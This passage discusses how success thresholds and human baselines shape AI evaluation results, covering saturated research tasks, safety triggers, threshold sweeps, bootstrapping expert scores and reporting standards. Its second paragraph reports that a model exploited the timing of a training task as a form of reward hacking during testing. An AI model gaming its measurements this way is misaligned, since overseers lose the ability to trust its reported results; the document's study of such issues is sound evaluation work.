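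Anthropic also tests AI research skills, with tasks such as speeding up a GPU kernel or the training of a language model, and rates the tasks by the hours a human expert would need. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of outside notes on that model's system card (the developer's report on its testing), gives speed-ups of 399 times for the kernel and 52 times for the training task. According to the notes, the model saturates all of Anthropic's automated tasks of this kind, so they can no longer measure further improvement.

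It is hard to estimate how long people would need to achieve a speed-up of 52 times. The time they need for a smaller speed-up is only a minimum, and the larger one could take a few more hours or several months. Very high scores also need more checking. The notes list an exploit of the timing in the training task as one of two new kinds of reward hacking that the model showed during testing.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the same system card, goes further and infers that Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon is probably above 40 hours, because the model completed two of three research tasks that would take an expert longer than that. Three tasks are too few to support this inference. An agent that completes such tasks only a quarter of the time would still have a 16% chance of completing at least two of three (own calculation).

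### Safety triggers and progress measures

Saturation is a defect in a measure of progress because a saturated test can no longer rank new models. A developer uses a safety trigger to decide whether a model might have a dangerous ability and so needs more safeguards or a closer look. This doesn't require ranking models, only knowing which side of the threshold the model is on. Chan and colleagues suggest MLE-bench as a possible test of this kind for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

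A human threshold used as a trigger works best for ruling an ability out. If a model can't do a few hours of well-defined research work, it probably can't automate research. But a model that can do that work may still be unable to choose research questions or carry out a long project, so passing means only that the test can no longer rule out the ability.

Mythos Preview saturated the automated tasks, but Anthropic concluded that it did not pose the risk of automated AI research. According to outside notes, Anthropic held this view with less confidence than ever. It had to rely on other evidence instead of the task scores. In an internal survey, 1 of 18 people thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic also examined an acceleration in its models' capabilities and attributed it to human research.

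*excerpts and notes on mythos model card* quotes Anthropic as saying that it interviewed the people behind the advances and found that they had not had significant help from AI. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it is least able to support publicly, because the details are sensitive. Outsiders can check a task score if the developer publishes the task and the runs, but they can't check these interviews, and Anthropic, which interprets them, wants to continue developing the model. Once a trigger is saturated, the decision therefore depends on evidence that is richer but much harder to verify.

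This threshold also didn't determine whether Anthropic would release the model. Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available because of its large increase in capabilities, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

The purpose also affects how evaluators should run the agents. A progress measure needs the same conditions for every model, so ARC Prize's standard set-up (62.7% for Astra) is the better basis for comparing developers. For a trigger, the result with the best available set-up (99.9% for Astra) matters more, since anyone who wants to use the dangerous ability will look for that set-up.

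Evaluators also choose how many attempts to allow. On MLE-bench, o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt and in 34.1% with the best of eight. The second figure is the relevant one if a single success could do harm, or if someone can run the agent eight times and keep the best entry. The model would reach a trigger set at 25% only if it were scored on the best of eight attempts.

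Partial credit can give developers earlier warning than full completion. On OSWorld 2.0, every model on the chart scored 0% for full completion of the longest tasks, those above 163 minutes, while partial scores on long tasks remained high. Partial credit also produces more false alarms, because an agent can pass many checkpoints without being able to finish the work.

Evaluators may also have to change a threshold after seeing results, as ARC Prize did in April. They can keep a progress measure consistent by rescoring old runs under the new rule. But if the threshold triggers safety measures, making it harder to reach could let a model avoid safeguards that the original rule would have required. ARC Prize had understandable reasons for its change, but a developer that changed a safety threshold just as its own model approached it would need to show that it would have made the change anyway.

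## Testing and reporting how far a result depends on its threshold

A threshold sweep recomputes a result at several success thresholds to see how much it changes. It is cheap because the evaluator only regrades existing runs, but it takes some preparation. An evaluator can follow these steps, and a reader can ask for them:

1. Before running any agent, write down the success threshold, the reason for it, and the range of thresholds to test.
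2. Report what share of human runs reaches the threshold.
3. Keep and publish the raw score of every human and agent run.
4. Recompute the pass rates across the range, and the task lengths too if the threshold decides which human runs count.
5. Resample the human scores together with the tasks and the agents' runs.
6. Report separately whether the level, the ranking and the trend survive.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

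Fixing the threshold in advance prevents researchers from choosing the cut-off that gives the most convincing result, which is the practice Altman and Royston object to most. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, lists the analysis plan, the definition of a correct answer and the calibration of baselines among the things to settle before running an evaluation.

The evaluator should also explain the choice of threshold, because "human performance" can mean very different levels. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) collected 20 attempts at each problem from a pool of 517 online participants, and used the 80th percentile of the 20 scores as "human" performance. It explains that the scores often reflected effort more than ability, and that the threshold was meant to represent the average engaged person. Only about one in five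 attempts reaches this level, unless many scores are tied. A reader who thinks the threshold is too strict can still see the reason for it.

*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments, sets the threshold for each task at the best attempt from at least two experts. The best of two experts outscores two-thirds of similar experts on average, and the best of four outscores 80% (own calculation). Tasks with more experts therefore tend to have higher thresholds, so reports should state the number of experts per task.

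An agent's pass rate is easier to interpret alongside the human pass rate. In the eight-expert example, the agent passed 1 of 8 runs at the experts' mean score, but the experts themselves passed only 3 of 8. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, reports that people succeeded in 495 of 733 attempts, or 67.5%. An overall rate can hide a much lower one on long tasks, as METR's baselines showed, so evaluators should also report the human pass rate by task length.

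### Running the sweep

The range should cover the thresholds that a reasonable critic might have chosen. If the threshold comes from human scores, the evaluator could test every threshold from the experts' 25th percentile to their 75th. If the threshold is a specification, the range could include the levels of quality at which someone would use the work differently, such as code that needs small fixes and code that is ready to merge.

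Evaluators can't use prediction accuracy to find the right threshold, because changing the threshold changes which runs count as successes. METR, like Nguyen and Fithian, could compare success curves on held-out tasks because every curve was tested against the same successes and failures. If a threshold were so high that every agent failed, a curve could predict the results perfectly, but evaluators would learn nothing about the agents from it.

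Raw scores also let other researchers check whether a difference comes from the scoring rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) re-examined programs that learn to play Atari video games by trial and error. The published score for one program, CURL, was its best result from ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older program, DER, the same way, its score was far higher than CURL's published one. They released the individual runs from their experiments and urged others to do the same.

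### Uncertainty in the human scores

METR's resampling of task families, tasks and runs is a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random and repeats the analysis on each new sample. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times. A sample may include one task twice and leave out another, so the spread of the results shows how much the result depends on which tasks and runs happened to be in the data.

Every draw uses the same success thresholds, so the intervals are calculated as if each threshold were known exactly. If METR had hired other experts for RE-Bench, their mean scores would have been different. The noise tests by Kwa and colleagues and by METR change only the task lengths, not the human scores behind a threshold. Nguyen and Fithian also start from METR's recorded successes and failures. So none of these analyses includes the uncertainty in a threshold based on human scores.

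*ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biology skills relevant to biosecurity, also shows the experts' mean as a single dashed line with no interval, although it plots an interval around each model's score.

*HugAgent* (2025), which tests whether models can predict how individual people reason, resamples its 54 human participants 1,000 times and repeats the whole analysis each time. On one of its two tasks, no model's interval goes above 72.7, while the human interval starts at 80.9. On the other task, the models' intervals overlap the human one, so *HugAgent* does not claim a difference. It doesn't use a success threshold, but an evaluator could apply the same method to one.

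#### Resampling the eight experts

The invented scores for the eight experts have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.63. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of eight, or about 0.22, so thresholds one standard error below and above the mean are about 0.58 and 1.02. Six of the same eight agent runs pass at the lower threshold, and none pass at the higher one.

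The evaluator can use a bootstrap to estimate how likely such results are. Each draw takes eight scores at random from the experts' eight, allowing repeats, and their mean becomes the new threshold. With the agent's scores held fixed, at least six of its eight runs pass in 26% of all possible draws, and none pass in 29%. A 95% interval for the number of passes runs from 0 to 7 (own calculation).

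Reducing the standard error to 0.10 would take about 40 experts. Using more tasks also helps. In this example, the pass rate has a standard deviation of about 33 percentage points across the draws, which would fall to about 15 points for the average of five such tasks if the errors in the thresholds were independent (own calculations). Averaging would not remove a problem that affected every threshold, such as people having AI tools on all five tasks.

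Even this interval may be too narrow. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for a program's mean score on a single game often missed the true value more than their confidence level allows, even with 30 runs. Few evaluations have close to 30 expert runs per task.

#### Adding human scores to METR's method

To include this uncertainty in a time horizon, an evaluator could resample task families and tasks as METR does, then resample the human runs on each task and recalculate that task's threshold. The evaluator would then resample the agents' runs, grade their raw scores against the new thresholds, and fit the horizons. On HCAST, the resampled human runs would also set each task's length. If the same people attempted several tasks, the evaluator should resample people instead of separate runs, as *HugAgent* does.

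Every agent should face the same tasks and thresholds within a draw. METR currently makes separate draws for each model. This works for a model's own interval, but comparing two models' intervals doesn't properly measure the uncertainty in the difference between the models.

### Level, ranking and trend

A change in the threshold can make an agent's pass rate meaningless as a measure of its level while the agent still ranks ahead of others. It can also reverse the ranking. Suppose a second agent attempts the same task as the agent above and scores 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.95, 1.10 and 1.40 (invented numbers). Its scores vary much more, so it is the "erratic agent" in the table and the first is the "steady agent".

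| Success threshold | Experts who pass | Steady agent: runs that pass | Erratic agent: runs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 0.80 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| 1.02 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The ranking reverses when the threshold moves within one standard error of the experts' mean. When the experts' scores are resampled, the steady agent leads in 37% of draws and the erratic agent in about 55%, with ties in the rest (own calculation). These results don't support a claim that either agent is better at reaching the average expert's level. If the other agent had instead scored 0.1 less than the steady agent in every run, it could not have passed more often at any threshold, so the ranking would hold even though neither agent's level was certain.

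METR (2026) says the error bars are slightly smaller for comparisons between models than for a single model's time horizon, because the models' results are correlated. Even so, METR sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reports a similar pattern for mathematical programming problems. It compares METR's success curve with one that falls exponentially as human time increases. The two curves give closely matching rankings, but their horizons agree only in order of magnitude. It also notes that the horizons depend on the choice of human baseline.

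The trend in capability can be more certain than any single measured level. Kwa and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. This interval also keeps the success thresholds fixed, so a threshold sweep should include refitting the trend at each threshold and reporting how the doubling time changes.

A stable doubling time still doesn't determine the long-term forecast. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), four trend shapes fit METR's data equally well. AIs reach a 125-year horizon between June 2031 and October 2033 if growth is steadily exponential, and between July 2028 and March 2032 under a curve that allows growth to speed up. An evaluator might therefore find rapid growth at every threshold in the range, but a forecast date that changes with the threshold.

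### Reporting more than one cut

An evaluator can also report results that depend less on a single threshold, such as a curve over all thresholds, the probability that the agent beats a random human run, or an average score relative to people.

#### A curve over all thresholds

Agarwal and colleagues recommend plotting the share of runs that score above each possible threshold. Readers can then choose the threshold that matters to them, and one unusually high-scoring run barely changes the curve. For Atari games, they use a scale where random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. KernelBench's scores at several speed-ups are points on a similar curve.

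However, the curves often cross, so they may not show which program is better overall. On 55 Atari games, a program called IQN did better than another, Rainbow, at thresholds of at least twice the human score, but worse at lower thresholds. Time horizons have the same problem, since an agent would have a different horizon at each threshold. Agarwal and colleagues also compute their uncertainty bands by resampling the programs' runs with the human score fixed at 1, so the bands leave out any uncertainty in the human score.

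#### The probability of beating a random human run

Ho compares a randomly chosen test score from one year with one from another, and this measure does the same with agent and human runs. It pairs every agent run with every human run and gives the share of pairs that the agent wins, counting a tie as half a win. The steady agent's eight runs and the experts' eight runs make 64 pairs. The agent wins 33 and ties 2, so its probability is 34/64, or 53%. The erratic agent wins 26 and ties 2, so its probability is 27/64, or 42% (own calculations).

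As in Ho's version, 50% means that neither side tends to win, and the choice of scale doesn't affect the result. The measure equals the average of the eight pass rates found by setting the threshold at each expert's score in turn, with ties again counting as half. It is therefore more stable than the pass rate at the mean. When any one expert is left out, the steady agent scores between 46% and 61% on this measure, while its pass rate at the experts' mean ranges from 12.5% to 75%. But with only eight experts, sampling error in the human scores alone gives a standard error of about 16 percentage points (own calculations).

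The measure ignores the size of a win, so it can't distinguish a 1% improvement on every task from a 100% improvement, as Agarwal and colleagues point out for comparisons between programs. It also can't show further progress by an agent that already beats every expert in every run.

Estimating the chance that one program improves on another can expose weak claims. Agarwal and colleagues did this on Procgen, a set of 16 games, and found only a 40–50% chance that UCB-DrAC improved on a rival program it was supposed to have beaten.

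#### Human-normalised averages

An evaluator can also rescale each task so that a weak baseline scores 0 and the human average scores 1, then average the agent's results. If the baseline is a raw score of 0, the steady agent gets 0.85 and the erratic agent 0.78. Lowering or raising the human average by one standard error changes the steady agent's result to 1.18 or 0.67, a large change but less drastic than going from 6 passes to none (own calculations).

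These averages reflect partial progress and wide margins over human performance, but one task can dominate them. Two of the programs that Agarwal and colleagues examined scored more than 50 times the human level on the game James Bond. Across 55 games, a score of 50 times the human level on one game adds 0.9 to the average, almost as much as playing every game at the human level (own calculation). The median across games avoids this problem, but a program could score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median. Agarwal and colleagues prefer to average the middle half of all runs.

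The zero point also needs a justification. If a weak baseline scored 0.4 on the experts' task, setting zero there would lower the steady agent's result from 0.85 to 0.71 (own calculation). *TasteVal* creates a deliberately weak submission for each task and reports it alongside the expert baseline, so readers can see both ends of the scale.

The pass rate at a justified threshold is still the most direct measure for deciding whether to use an agent, provided the evaluator also shows the pass rate at nearby thresholds. For a claim about how an agent compares with people, the probability that it beats a random human run is better evidence.

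### What guidance asks evaluators to report about people

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models. Developers who use a human baseline should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and what resources they had. They should also report the human results and any differences between the human test and the AI test. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

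The standard calls for developers to justify their summary of human performance only if it is neither the mean nor the same measure they used for the model. A developer could therefore use the experts' mean without explaining why, even though the mean in the eight-expert example depended heavily on one person. For success thresholds, the standard would be better if it required a reason for every choice, including the mean.

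Developers don't consistently follow existing recommendations. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three developers included several recommended details, but they reported many others inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports. This sample is small, fairly old and from one field. The review suggests developers could improve quickly by copying each other's best practices and using the standard as a checklist.

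*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions and tools as the AI. This could work well for general reasoning tests. But on RE-Bench, most of these adults couldn't write a GPU kernel, so their average score would set a very low threshold.

Tests that need specialists can still match the conditions for humans and AI systems. *TasteVal* gives its experts and AI systems the same computing budget, time limit and AI model for writing code. Its experts may not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, since those are the skills it compares.
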